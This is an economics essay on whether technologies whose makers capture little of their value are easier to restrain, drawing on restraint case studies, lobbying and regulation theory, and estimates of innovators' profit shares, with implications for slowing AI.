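# Does private profit predict which technologies get restrained? Value capture, social value and the slowing of AI

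## The question and the terms it needs

Technological restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or forgoing a technology because of concern about its risks or ethics. Governments, professional bodies and companies have restrained nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified crops and many kinds of medical experiment. In the 2020s, people worried about artificial intelligence began looking to these cases to learn whether anyone could slow it down. One objection to using them as a guide is that several of the best-known examples promised large benefits to the public but rather little income to the firms that would have supplied them. If that low income explains why critics could hold them back, we can learn little from them about a technology that investors expect to be very profitable.

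In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts argued that restraint is common, in response to colleagues who thought slowing AI was futile or extreme. The essay lists technologies that have been researched or adopted far more slowly than they could have been because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), recreational drugs and much medical research. Grace guessed that each has substantial economic value. She added that countries with quite different cultures have often settled on similar caution, and that in the case of human genetic modification she knew of no explicit agreement to do so. She concluded that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces "feebler than commonly thought".

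The list does not show who would have received that value. The following April, Rick Korzekwa (2023) summed up three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at AI Impacts, in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The cases were nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials (trials that deliberately infect volunteers). Korzekwa put the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but could not tell how much of it any particular actor stood to gain. The temptation might have been "closer to $10B or $1T". Much of the gain from building more nuclear plants, for example, would have been better public health, which power companies cannot charge for. He called this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

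The doubt extends to whether the cases belong in the collection. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines its subject as situations where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. Yet some of the largest figures in the group's table of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, measure value to society. For geoengineering, the table gives $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That is the benefit of a cooler planet to everyone on it, which no company could have collected as revenue.

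Korzekwa did not treat the problem as fatal. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and some public bodies exist to create benefits such as better health and will pay for them, so a health ministry may want a vaccine that earns nobody any money. Heninger drew a bolder lesson in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which counted the same cases as long-term pauses that existing institutions had achieved. The two readings can both be right, because the pauses may be real and still be weak evidence of how strong a temptation those institutions can withstand.

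If nobody earned much from any of the technologies restrained so far, the historical record would not show whether public concern can stop any technology or only those without rich defenders. The distinction matters for AI, whose value Korzekwa expected to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, though he was unsure how it compared with drugs. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's essay argued that policymakers will find it harder to win support for regulating AI than they did for nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

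According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that take no deliberate action now may lose the option of restraining AI, or keep it only with great economic, political or social sacrifice, even if most people by then agree that restraint is necessary. Anyone deciding how much to spend on keeping that option open needs to estimate how strongly financial incentives will work against restraint.

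### Who gets the value

Two invented products illustrate the terms. A vaccine goes to 10 million people, each of whom would have paid up to $100, but the government caps the price at $10. Each dose also protects people who did not take it, because they are less likely to meet someone infectious, and that protection is worth another $100. A patented kitchen gadget sells to 2 million people for $100. Each buyer would have paid up to $150, and nobody else benefits. For simplicity, suppose neither product costs anything to make, so earnings equal sales revenue.

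*Captured value* is the money the makers earn, which is $100 million for the vaccine and $200 million for the gadget. *Consumer surplus* is what users were willing to pay minus what they paid. An *externality* is a cost or benefit to people who are not party to the decision, such as the protection a vaccine gives to unvaccinated people. *Social value* is the technology's total worth to everyone, before subtracting harms to third parties. The *capture share* is captured value divided by social value.

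| | Vaccine | Gadget | Vaccine, sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 2 million | 1 billion |
| Captured value | $100 million | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Consumer surplus | $900 million | $100 million | $90 billion |
| Benefit to others | $1 billion | none | $100 billion |
| Social value | $2 billion | $300 million | $200 billion |
| Capture share | 5% | 67% | 5% |

The first vaccine is worth almost seven times as much to society as the gadget, and its makers earn half as much.

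Externalities can also be harms. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Social value in the sense above excludes harms, so if the gadget's batteries did $50 million of fire damage to the neighbours, its social value would still be $300 million. The definition leaves harms out because restraint is a response to feared harm. If the measure had already subtracted the harm, the most feared technologies would look worthless, and their restraint would need no further explanation.

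The gadget's maker keeps two thirds of the value because a patent keeps rivals out. The general property is called *appropriability*, meaning how far the makers of an innovation can keep its value through patents, secrecy, lead time or control of complementary assets (the factories, sales networks and repair services that a product needs to reach its users). The economist David Teece set out the standard framework in a 1986 paper. A later version of that paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, calls protection "tight" where a technology is relatively easy to protect, like the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. Few technologies are this easy to protect. Protection is "loose" where it is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems.

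The profit that matters for restraint is what all the makers of a technology earn together, not just what its inventor earns. One of Teece's examples, the CAT scanner, shows why. The British firm EMI introduced this machine, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, but later entrants went on profiting. Anyone who wanted to restrict scanners would still have faced manufacturers with plenty to lose. Imitation reduces the makers' combined profit only where competition pushes prices down and so passes the value to users.

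### Restraint, neglect and delay

A technology can also stall without anyone trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928. According to Grace, nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay supports Grace's claim that fairly minor obstacles can hold up something very valuable, but it doesn't show what happens when people object to a technology, because hardly anybody objected to penicillin.

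Slow progress is *neglect* when it happens because nobody expects to be paid for the work. (Penicillin's eleven years may or may not be an example.) Low earnings could lead to neglect because investors who expect no return stay away. They could also lead to restraint, because when critics attack a technology that somebody does want to build, few people have enough money at stake to defend it. Counting neglected technologies as restrained would produce a strong link between low profit and restraint, whether or not profit protects anything. A workable test is to ask whether the technology would have gone ahead if nobody had objected to it.

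Even that test gets harder to apply as time passes, because restraint can make a technology look unprofitable. Korzekwa observes that limits on using a technology tend to hold back its development too. Products usually get cheaper as makers produce more of them, so a technology that regulators keep out of use stays expensive and unproven, and decades later it looks like something nobody wants to buy. An observer who measures profit then will mistake an effect of the restraint for its cause. The right figure is the profit makers expected before the restraint began, which is usually much harder to find.

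A definition of restraint must also specify how long it lasts. Grace counts three things as slowing AI, namely a general loss of speed, as from a fall in funding; a shift of effort from more dangerous to less dangerous work; and a halt to some category of work until people can be confident it is safe, which for an intrinsically unsafe system would mean permanently. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) introduces a long catalogue of delayed and abandoned technologies. Maas uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely.

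Part of the disagreement about history comes from this choice of measure. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that societies may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but will not forgo it. A twenty-year delay to a powerful technology would not contradict this claim. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They answer the example of human cloning by pointing out that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive edge.

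Evidence about mere delays matters for proposals to slow AI, even where it has no bearing on proposals to ban it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a decision-maker who learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, and who cannot undo what has been developed. In that model, holding back today has an option value because the decision-maker can still stop if bad news arrives in the meantime.

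### A hypothesis that could fail

The capture hypothesis is that, other things equal, people are more likely to restrain a technology whose makers earn less from it. Those other things include how dangerous the technology seems, how much it is worth to society, whether good substitutes exist and how early critics object to it.

"Earn less" could mean that makers keep a smaller share of a technology's value, in which case a technology is safest from restraint when its makers keep most of its value. Or it could mean that they earn a smaller absolute sum, which would matter because they can spend the money on lobbyists and lawyers whatever fraction of the total it represents. The two readings rank technologies of equal social value the same way, because captured value is the capture share multiplied by social value. They can differ only when social value differs, which the table's last column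 is meant to show. If the vaccine is sold to a billion people at the same price, the makers' share stays at 5% while their earnings rise to fifty times the gadget's. The worldwide vaccine should then be easier to restrain than the gadget if the share matters, but much harder if the sum does. Korzekwa's $10 billion and $1 trillion are sums. For AI, the choice between the readings could be decisive, because its developers might pass nearly all of its value on to users and still earn enough to fight any regulator.

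*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Barnett and colleagues, complains that their position is unfalsifiable because they can declare any feasible technology that goes unbuilt to have never been decisively important. A defender of the capture hypothesis could similarly explain away a ban on a lucrative technology by deciding afterwards that its makers had not been earning so much. To prevent this, we can measure captured value without looking at the outcome, using sales, profits or investors' forecasts that predate the restraint. The hypothesis would then fail if governments restrained very profitable technologies about as often as unprofitable ones that seemed equally dangerous, or if a technology met the same restraint where its makers earned a lot as where they earned little. A ban on one very profitable technology would not refute the hypothesis, since it is a claim about likelihood.

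The value-capture explanation could also turn out to be redundant. Barnett and colleagues explain the restraint of nuclear power by its substitutes, because people who give it up can still burn coal or gas. Korzekwa emphasizes social norms and the position of regulators, who take the blame when they approve something that goes badly and get little credit when it goes well. That asymmetry ought to make them wary of profitable and unprofitable products alike. Substitutes are harder to separate from value capture, because they reduce it as well. A company whose customers can turn to coal cannot charge much for its electricity, so cheap substitutes and low earnings will tend to occur together, and a simple correlation will not show which of them caused the restraint.

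Heninger's three case studies cannot answer the question because all three are cases of restraint, with no technologies that went ahead for comparison. They may also not be typical of restraint. Other possible cases that AI Impacts has listed but not investigated include chlorofluorocarbons (once common in refrigerators and spray cans), fracking and recreational drugs, all of which had or have plenty of paying customers.

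Other kinds of evidence are more informative. Measurements of how much value innovators usually capture would supply a base rate. If nearly all of them capture only a small share, then a low share among restrained technologies doesn't help explain why people restrained them. Statistical studies can test whether regulators treat profitable products differently, and comparisons across technologies can include lucrative ones that governments banned anyway. The most useful cases are those in which a technology's private value differed between countries or changed over time while its dangers stayed much the same, because most other factors that could explain the restraint then stay fixed too. AI is a further case, in which restraint is still disputed.

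## Economic theory: how private profit could protect a technology

The makers of a profitable technology can afford to develop it, test its safety and lobby for it. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory between 1962 and 1976 while asking why companies do too little research and why governments regulate industries in ways that seem to hurt the public. They were not writing about dangerous technologies, so applying their arguments to restraint takes extra steps, a few of which are weak.

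### Paying for development and for proof of safety

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is a classic account of why companies invest too little in research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed. Research also produces information, which others can copy cheaply and often learn just by seeing it used. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does anyone who goes on to test related metals, but no workable patent system could make them all pay. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful only for further research.

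Even an inventor with a perfect patent may have too little reason to attempt a big improvement. Suppose competing manufacturers sell a machine part for the $10 it costs them to make. Customers buy 4,000 at that price and would buy another 1,000 for each dollar the price fell. An inventor who cuts the cost to $8 can charge the manufacturers a royalty of $2 a part. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the whole gain of $8,000. An inventor who cuts the cost to $2 does best with a royalty of $6, which lowers the price to $8 and raises sales to 6,000. The royalties come to $36,000, and customers gain another $10,000 from the lower price. The sum captured is more than four times as large as for the first invention, but the capture share falls from 100% to 78%. If the second invention cost $40,000 to develop, its total gain would exceed that cost, but its inventor would lose money.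 Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

This theory explains why some technologies are neglected rather than why they are restrained, so it doesn't directly support the capture hypothesis. But neglect may still matter later, because a technology that has attracted little money will have few employees, investors or satisfied customers to defend it when critics arrive.

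The connection to restraint is closer where a regulator forbids a product until somebody proves it safe. Test results are information too, and a rival selling the same product may be able to rely on them without paying for them. Suppose safety trials cost $150 million for either the imaginary vaccine, which earns its makers $100 million, or the kitchen gadget, which earns $200 million. The gadget's maker will pay for the trials and the vaccine's makers won't, so a safety rule keeps the vaccine off the market although it is worth $2 billion to the public. This counts as restraint because the vaccine would have gone on sale if nobody had worried about its safety, and the makers' low earnings helped cause it.

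Total earnings matter here because they have to cover the fixed cost of the trials. If the makers could sell the same vaccine worldwide, they would still capture only 5% of its value, but they would earn $10 billion and could easily cover that cost.

Paying for trials protects a technology only if the results are good or the company can hide the bad ones. Where the law allows a product until somebody proves it harmful, critics have to raise the money for research, and a rich company may prefer that nobody does the research.

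### Few people with much to lose

An industry can out-lobby the public even though the public is much larger and may have more to lose in total. Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups usually fail to act on interests their members share. Members benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they contribute, and one person's contribution hardly affects the result. Rational, self-interested members therefore leave the work to others, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it. Large groups organise only if they can compel members to contribute, as some trade unions do, or offer them a separate benefit for contributing. Small groups may organise without either, because a single member can gain enough to justify acting alone. Even so, small groups tend to do less than would be best for them, and their largest member bears a disproportionate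 share of the cost.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) applied similar reasoning to government, proposing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. At the time, limits on oil imports were costing Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler thought informed voters would have rejected them in a direct vote. But he argued that if a legislator denied ten large industries their favours, all ten would work to elect somebody else, and people who mildly opposed each favour would not provide enough support to keep the legislator in office. He also thought that the cost of obtaining legislation rises less than proportionally with an industry's size, which shuts out the smallest industries unless they have some special advantage. If he was right, a technology that earns its makers very little may have no effective lobby.

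One of Stigler's tests concerned trucks, a new technology that the railways wanted to hold back. Trucks began to carry freight between American cities in the 1920s and took business from the railways. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served just one. He found that weight limits were looser in states where more farms had trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer (trucks competed less well over long distances) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

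The railways were protecting their income, not public safety, so the weight limits are an imperfect example of restraint. But they show that a technology's support can come from its users and its opposition from competitors. Farmers supported trucks because they used them, and the truck makers' profits play no part in the explanation. Stigler's evidence was also uneven. When he tried to explain why some states licensed eleven occupations earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

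The economist Sam Peltzman put the theory into mathematical form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician wants support from both producers, who want a high price, and consumers, who want a low one. The politician raises the price until a further small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it gained among producers. This price is below the one a monopolist would choose, so even a powerful industry doesn't get everything it wants. If we replace the price with the strictness of safety rules, we should expect a profitable technology to face some rules that its makers dislike, but seldom a ban.

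### A lobbying contest

Economists often describe lobbying as a lottery in which each side buys tickets, a model Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Let R be what a technology's makers will lose if the government stops it, and D what its organised opponents will lose if it goes ahead. The makers spend x on lobbying and the opponents spend y. Neither side gets its money back, and the technology survives with probability x/(x + y).

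The makers should keep spending until one more dollar raises their expected winnings by a dollar, which happens when Ry/(x + y)² = 1. The same reasoning for the opponents gives Dx/(x + y)² = 1. Together these equations imply Ry = Dx, so the two sides spend in proportion to what they have at stake, and the technology survives with probability R/(R + D).

Suppose the opponents of three different technologies have $3 billion at stake in each case.

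| | Worth $100 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture share | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Makers' stake (R) | $2 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Makers spend | $0.48 billion | $1.17 billion | $2.27 billion |
| Opponents spend | $0.72 billion | $0.70 billion | $0.34 billion |
| Chance of survival | 40% | 62.5% | 87% |

The technologies worth $100 billion and $1,000 billion both have a capture share of 2%, close to the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep on average. Yet the $100 billion technology will probably be stopped, while the $1,000 billion one will probably survive. The $10 billion technology has by far the highest share, but its chance of survival is between those of the other two. As long as the opposition stays the same, the outcome depends on the amount of private profit at stake, not on the capture share by itself.

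A rich industry also discourages its opponents. The opponents have $3 billion at stake in every column, but they spend less than half as much against makers with $20 billion at stake as against makers with $2 billion, because each dollar improves their chances less. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) surveys many variations on this contest. In some of them, the contenders with less at stake stay out altogether, which may help explain why so few groups actively lobby.

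The formula treats each side as a single decision-maker, which Olson's argument suggests is often wrong. If ten equal companies share the $20 billion and decide separately how much to spend, each will weigh a dollar of lobbying against its own $2 billion. Together they will spend only as much as a single company with $2 billion at stake, and the technology's chance of survival will drop from 87% to 40%. If one company holds half of the $20 billion, it will do all the lobbying itself and the chance will be 77%. The effect is much larger for the public. A million people who each stand to lose $3,000 have $3 billion at stake together, but if none of them will spend more than their own loss justifies, they will offer practically no resistance. D therefore has to measure what organised opponents would lose, which can be far less than the total harm.

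One side's spending may also be more effective than the other's. If a sympathetic public makes each dollar the opponents spend as effective as five of the makers', the chance of survival becomes R/(R + 5D), which is 57% instead of 87% for the richest technology. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues cite a similar result in which a contender's greater effectiveness can make up for a rival's greater stake. Opponents who have frightening evidence or a trusted doctor as a spokesperson may not need much money.

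The exact percentages depend on the lottery formula too. Under that formula, a side that spends nothing always loses to a side that spends anything. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that the results differ significantly if success depends instead on the difference between the two sides' spending. In that case, a side that spends nothing can still have a chance. The table illustrates how the stakes interact and is not a forecast for any real technology.

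R also differs from a company's revenue. A company has little to lose from a ban, whatever its sales, if it could move its engineers and factories to something equally profitable, but a start-up with no sales may have a great deal to lose. Stigler observed that if political action is an investment, a group's income limits how much it can spend only when capital markets work badly. If investors will lend against future profits, an industry can spend heavily on political action before it earns anything.

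The formula also omits three other things that could matter a lot. R counts only the makers' stakes, but users can have large stakes too, as farmers did with trucks. Officials may have their own opinions about whether a technology is too dangerous to allow. And real disputes seldom end in a single decision to permit or forbid. We can read 40% as the share of its market that a technology keeps, rather than as its chance of surviving, but the formula still doesn't predict how long a restriction will last or whether the losers will come back with more money.

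### When more capable technology does more harm

The table keeps the opponents' stake at $3 billion however valuable the technology becomes. This is a strong assumption, because a more capable technology can often do more damage. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead assume that potential damage grows in proportion to capability. Their model contains no lobbyists. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a risky new technology, and how quickly companies would adopt it without regulation.

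In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, but at first nobody knows whether it does. If a disaster happens, it damages every sector using the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as a real example, since it may be impossible to get chatbots out of secondary education even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

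People learn by waiting, because every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Bayes' rule then puts the probability at about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when

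extra output per year > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The lifetime loss consists of the output the sector would have had from returning to the old technology, plus the damage from the new one, minus what the new one still produces. With the example's starting values, the three numbers multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.005. A sector should therefore wait if getting stuck would cost it more than 200 times the extra output it could have this year.

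In the example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so at first no sector should switch. As the new one becomes more productive than the old and the probability of disaster falls, it becomes worth adopting, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least harm. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector under the best plan.

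If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because the technology's potential damage grows faster too, and because a short delay forgoes little compared with the benefits that will accumulate over the following decades. This result depends on damage being large. Where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the new technology's output in a sector, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

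Companies follow the same rule, except that they count only the damage that falls on themselves. They therefore underestimate the harm from getting stuck and switch too early. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for the social media platforms that carry it. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its companies ignore would correct both mistakes, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector to set it. A uniform tax can delay adoption without changing the order. If the order is wrong, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may work better.

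The companies in this model are users of the technology, and by assumption they keep everything they produce as profit. If a company instead kept all the output of the old technology but only part of the output of the new one, it would switch later, and the delay would offset some of the damage it ignores. Low value capture could therefore accidentally slow the adoption of a dangerous technology, though not necessarily by the right amount.

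The assumption that harm grows with capability also changes the lobbying contest. If organised opponents stand to lose 3% of a technology's social value instead of a flat $3 billion, the technology worth $100 billion still has a 40% chance of survival. The opponents of the $1,000 billion technology now have $30 billion at stake against its makers' $20 billion, so its chance falls from 87% to the same 40%. The $10 billion technology, whose makers keep half its value, has a 94% chance. Social value appears in both stakes and cancels out, so with the opponents' share fixed, the chance of survival depends only on the share the makers capture.

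Whether the share or the makers' total earnings is the better guide therefore depends on how the opposition grows. An established industry that loses customers to a new technology will usually lose more if the technology is more useful, and it has the means to organise. People who face a small risk of a disaster mostly lack those means. If they make up most of those at risk, D will stay small even for a very dangerous technology, and total earnings will again be the better guide.

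### Why the prediction could fail or reverse

Restrictions reduce earnings, so banned technologies would look unprofitable afterwards even if governments had chosen them at random. Forecasts made before a ban are a better guide, but they are also distorted, because investors account for the chance of a ban. If a technology would earn $20 billion when permitted, and investors expect a 50% chance of a ban, they will value it at about $10 billion. The relevant figure is what the makers would earn without restrictions, which market prices understate most for the technologies that investors think most likely to be banned.

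Restrictions can also raise earnings by keeping competitors out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited an estimate that federal control over deposit insurance had reduced the rate of new bank openings by 60%. An established company may welcome safety rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet, and this may be one reason some firms ask to be regulated. An observer who saw large profits and strict rules in such industries might wrongly conclude that profit offers no protection.

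High earnings may also provoke restraint, because they give governments something to tax and campaigners a conspicuous target. Stigler acknowledged that some industries, such as whiskey and playing cards, carried unusually heavy taxes, though he regarded such burdensome regulation as exceptional. He also expected larger industries to arouse more opposition, because the favours they ask for cost other people more. In the contest, D would then rise with R. If the two rose in proportion, extra profit would give a technology no extra protection.

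A few large companies can pay for a lobbying campaign more easily than many small ones can, but a government can also more easily inspect them and notice if they break the rules. Stigler wrote that limits on the supply of domestic servants would be very hard to enforce, and that bus companies could not efficiently suppress competition from private car-pooling. A technology that anyone can copy at home might earn nobody much money and still be nearly impossible to stop. Since patents and secrecy tend to limit the number of suppliers, some of the most profitable technologies may be among the easiest to police.

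Finally, governments want some technologies regardless of what private companies can earn from them. Arrow concluded that enough research would take place only if the government, or another body that does not need to make a profit, paid for part of it. He observed that governments already had an important role in agriculture, medicine and aeronautics. Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, in a comment published with Arrow's paper, described how government funding had changed the development of military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and competed for a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, and the government paid from the design stage onwards, so the companies risked almost nothing.

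A weapon developed for a government can go ahead even if its manufacturers earn only a modest fee, because the government that would have to restrain it is also the customer. A comparison that mixed weapons with consumer products could therefore find no link between profit and restraint, even if profit strongly protected the consumer products.

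## Measurements of how much value makers capture

Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If that is typical, most technologies resemble the imaginary vaccine, whose makers captured 5%, and very few resemble the kitchen gadget, whose maker captured 67%. But the estimate covers only part of what makers earn, and the average could hide large differences between products.

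### How 7% becomes 2.2%

Nordhaus set out to measure the profit that an innovation brings in beyond the normal return on the money and risk that went into it. Suppose a manufacturer finds a way to make a $10 part for $9. If competitors could copy the method at once, the price would fall to $9 and customers would gain the whole dollar. If the manufacturer can keep 7% of the saving, the price falls to $9.07. Imitators, expiring patents and better products then reduce the extra profit, by 20% a year in Nordhaus's model. The manufacturer therefore keeps 7 cents of the dollar at first, 2.6 cents after five years and less than 1 cent after ten, while society still saves the whole dollar.

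Nordhaus inferred the 7% from government statistics on all American business outside farming. If innovators kept much of the value they created, businesses should have had higher profit margins when productivity was growing quickly. He compared margins (income from property divided by total costs) with the growth of multifactor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). In one version, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a margin 0.39 percentage points higher. If extra profits decay by 20% a year, businesses are always collecting about five years' worth (1/0.2) of first-year profits, so the initial share is 0.39 divided by five, or 7.8%. Eight versions of the comparison gave shares between 5.9% and 10.4%, and Nordhaus took 7% as his central estimate.

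The remaining step is to compare these profits with everything the innovation will ever be worth. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounted future profits by 10% a year. If the saving grows with the economy and we discount it at the same rate, an innovation that saves $1 in its first year has these present values:

value to everyone = $1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = $14.29

extra profit = $0.07 / (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03) = $0.26

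The profit is 1.8% of the total. Nordhaus gives 2.2% but doesn't print a formula. The calculation above produces 2.2% if the initial share is 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates.

Nordhaus assumed the 20% decay rate, based on how long companies keep renewing their patents. The initial share depends heavily on this rate, falling from 7.8% to 3.9% if the rate is 10% and rising to 15.7% if it is 40%. But the lifetime share only moves between 1.6% and 2.3%, because a high initial share that disappears quickly is worth about as much as a low one that lasts. Nordhaus's own range, across all his estimates, was 1.3% to 3.3%.

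The discount rate makes more difference. Lowering it from 10% to 5% raises the extra profit slightly, from 26 cents to 32, but raises the value to everyone from $14.29 to $50. The makers' share falls from 1.8% to 0.6%, although they are no worse off. This is a reason to doubt that capture shares predict lobbying, since a company's willingness to fight a ban doesn't depend on how much an economist values benefits to other people in 2080.

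The statistical evidence is not very strong either. Profits and productivity both rise in economic booms, often for reasons unrelated to innovation. Nordhaus blamed this for the nonsensical results he got when he tried to estimate how extra profits build up and decay from year to year. The same problem could affect his simpler comparisons, though it should affect those that average over ten years less. American companies also use foreign inventions and sell their own abroad, and he could not tell whether this made the estimate too high or too low.

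The method suits the capture hypothesis in one respect, because its data combine all businesses and so include extra profits that went to imitators. For the CAT scanner, the data would include the earnings of the companies that overtook EMI as well as EMI's own.

### What the estimate leaves out

Nordhaus's 2.2% figure excludes the normal return on research. If a company spends $100 million developing a product and earns back the $100 million, plus what it could have made on an equally risky investment elsewhere, he counts its extra profit as zero. Yet a ban the day before the product went on sale would cost the company everything it expected to earn. It would presumably spend a lot to prevent that, so 2.2% understates what makers have at stake.

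Estimates of the social return to research give a rough idea of how large the shortfall is. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) imagined that the United States stopped innovating for a year, then resumed where it left off. The country would save one year's spending on research and development, about 2.7% of GDP. Every later improvement would arrive a year late, making the country 1.8% poorer in each future year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36% of a year's GDP, which is 13.3 times the saving. A dollar of research therefore produces an average of $13.30 in benefits.

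This calculation includes failed projects, which case studies of famous inventions tend to leave out, but it attributes all growth in income per person to research. Jones and Summers tried various corrections. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, a dollar of research produces $4.90. If new ideas require new machines, and the cost of those machines is included, the figure is between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise the figure, because official statistics probably understate improvements in product quality and mostly ignore longer lives. Jones and Summers regarded $5 as a conservative estimate and thought $10 or even $20 could easily be right.

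The estimate of $13.30 in benefits per $1 of research does not show who receives those benefits. But private investors would not keep paying for research if they regularly lost money on it. If they break even, they recover $1 of every $13.30, or 7.5%. The break-even share is 20% if the true benefit is $5 and 5% if it is $20. These figures are a little too high, because governments pay for some of the research and don't need their money back. Even so, counting the costs they recover, makers probably capture several times Nordhaus's 2.2%, but much less than half of the total.

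Publicly funded research also appears to be worth far more than it costs. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates the social return on American government research outside defence at 140% to 210%, according to ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025). A Congressional Budget Office working paper, described in Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off?* (2026), gives a more modest figure of $3.57 to $3.82 in extra GDP over 30 years for each federal dollar spent.

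Countries also fail to capture all the value they create. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) roughly calculates that the United States receives only about half of the productivity gains from its non-defence public research. Korzekwa is right that public bodies may want a technology that earns nobody any money, but a national government that looks after its own citizens will still undervalue benefits to foreigners.

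Finally, makers decide how hard to defend a technology before they know what it will earn. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of American computer, software and communications companies rose by roughly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that a rise of about this size would be justified if the companies could keep at least half of the value they created. If they could keep only 7%, the rise should have been about $410 billion. He doubted they could keep even that much, because information is cheap to copy and new competitors could enter easily. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), a revision of the paper, he blamed the bubble on investors overestimating the share that companies would keep. Even when investors' forecasts are a poor guide to what a technology will earn, they may be a good guide to how much its makers will spend defending it, at least until the bubble bursts.

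### Vaccines against COVID-19

Vaccine makers captured an unusually small share of the very large value of their vaccines during the pandemic. In early 2021, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that the capacity to provide 3 billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion over two years. That is about $5,800 for each course of annual capacity, while governments were paying between $6 and $40 a course.

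Dividing the price by $5,800 understates the makers' share slightly, because a production line that can make one course a year makes nearly two in two years. In the 23 months that Castillo and colleagues expected it to take to vaccinate 70% of the world, this capacity could produce about 5.4 billion courses. At the prices in the contracts, these would bring in between $32 billion and $215 billion, which is 0.2% to 1.2% of $17.4 trillion. (These are sales, so profits would be lower.)

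The estimate of social value depends mainly on how much harm the pandemic was doing. Castillo and colleagues assumed $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost GDP, to allow for deaths, illness and missed schooling. If we count only lost GDP, the benefit halves and the makers' share doubles, to between 0.4% and 2.5%.

Makers had even less reason to care about speed. Castillo and colleagues calculated that capacity for another billion courses a year would be worth $989 billion if ready in April 2021 and $576 billion if ready in July. But a company with a contract for a fixed number of courses at a fixed price earns the same revenue if it builds a smaller factory and takes longer to deliver. Unless the contract rewards early delivery, the company captures almost none of the benefit of finishing sooner.

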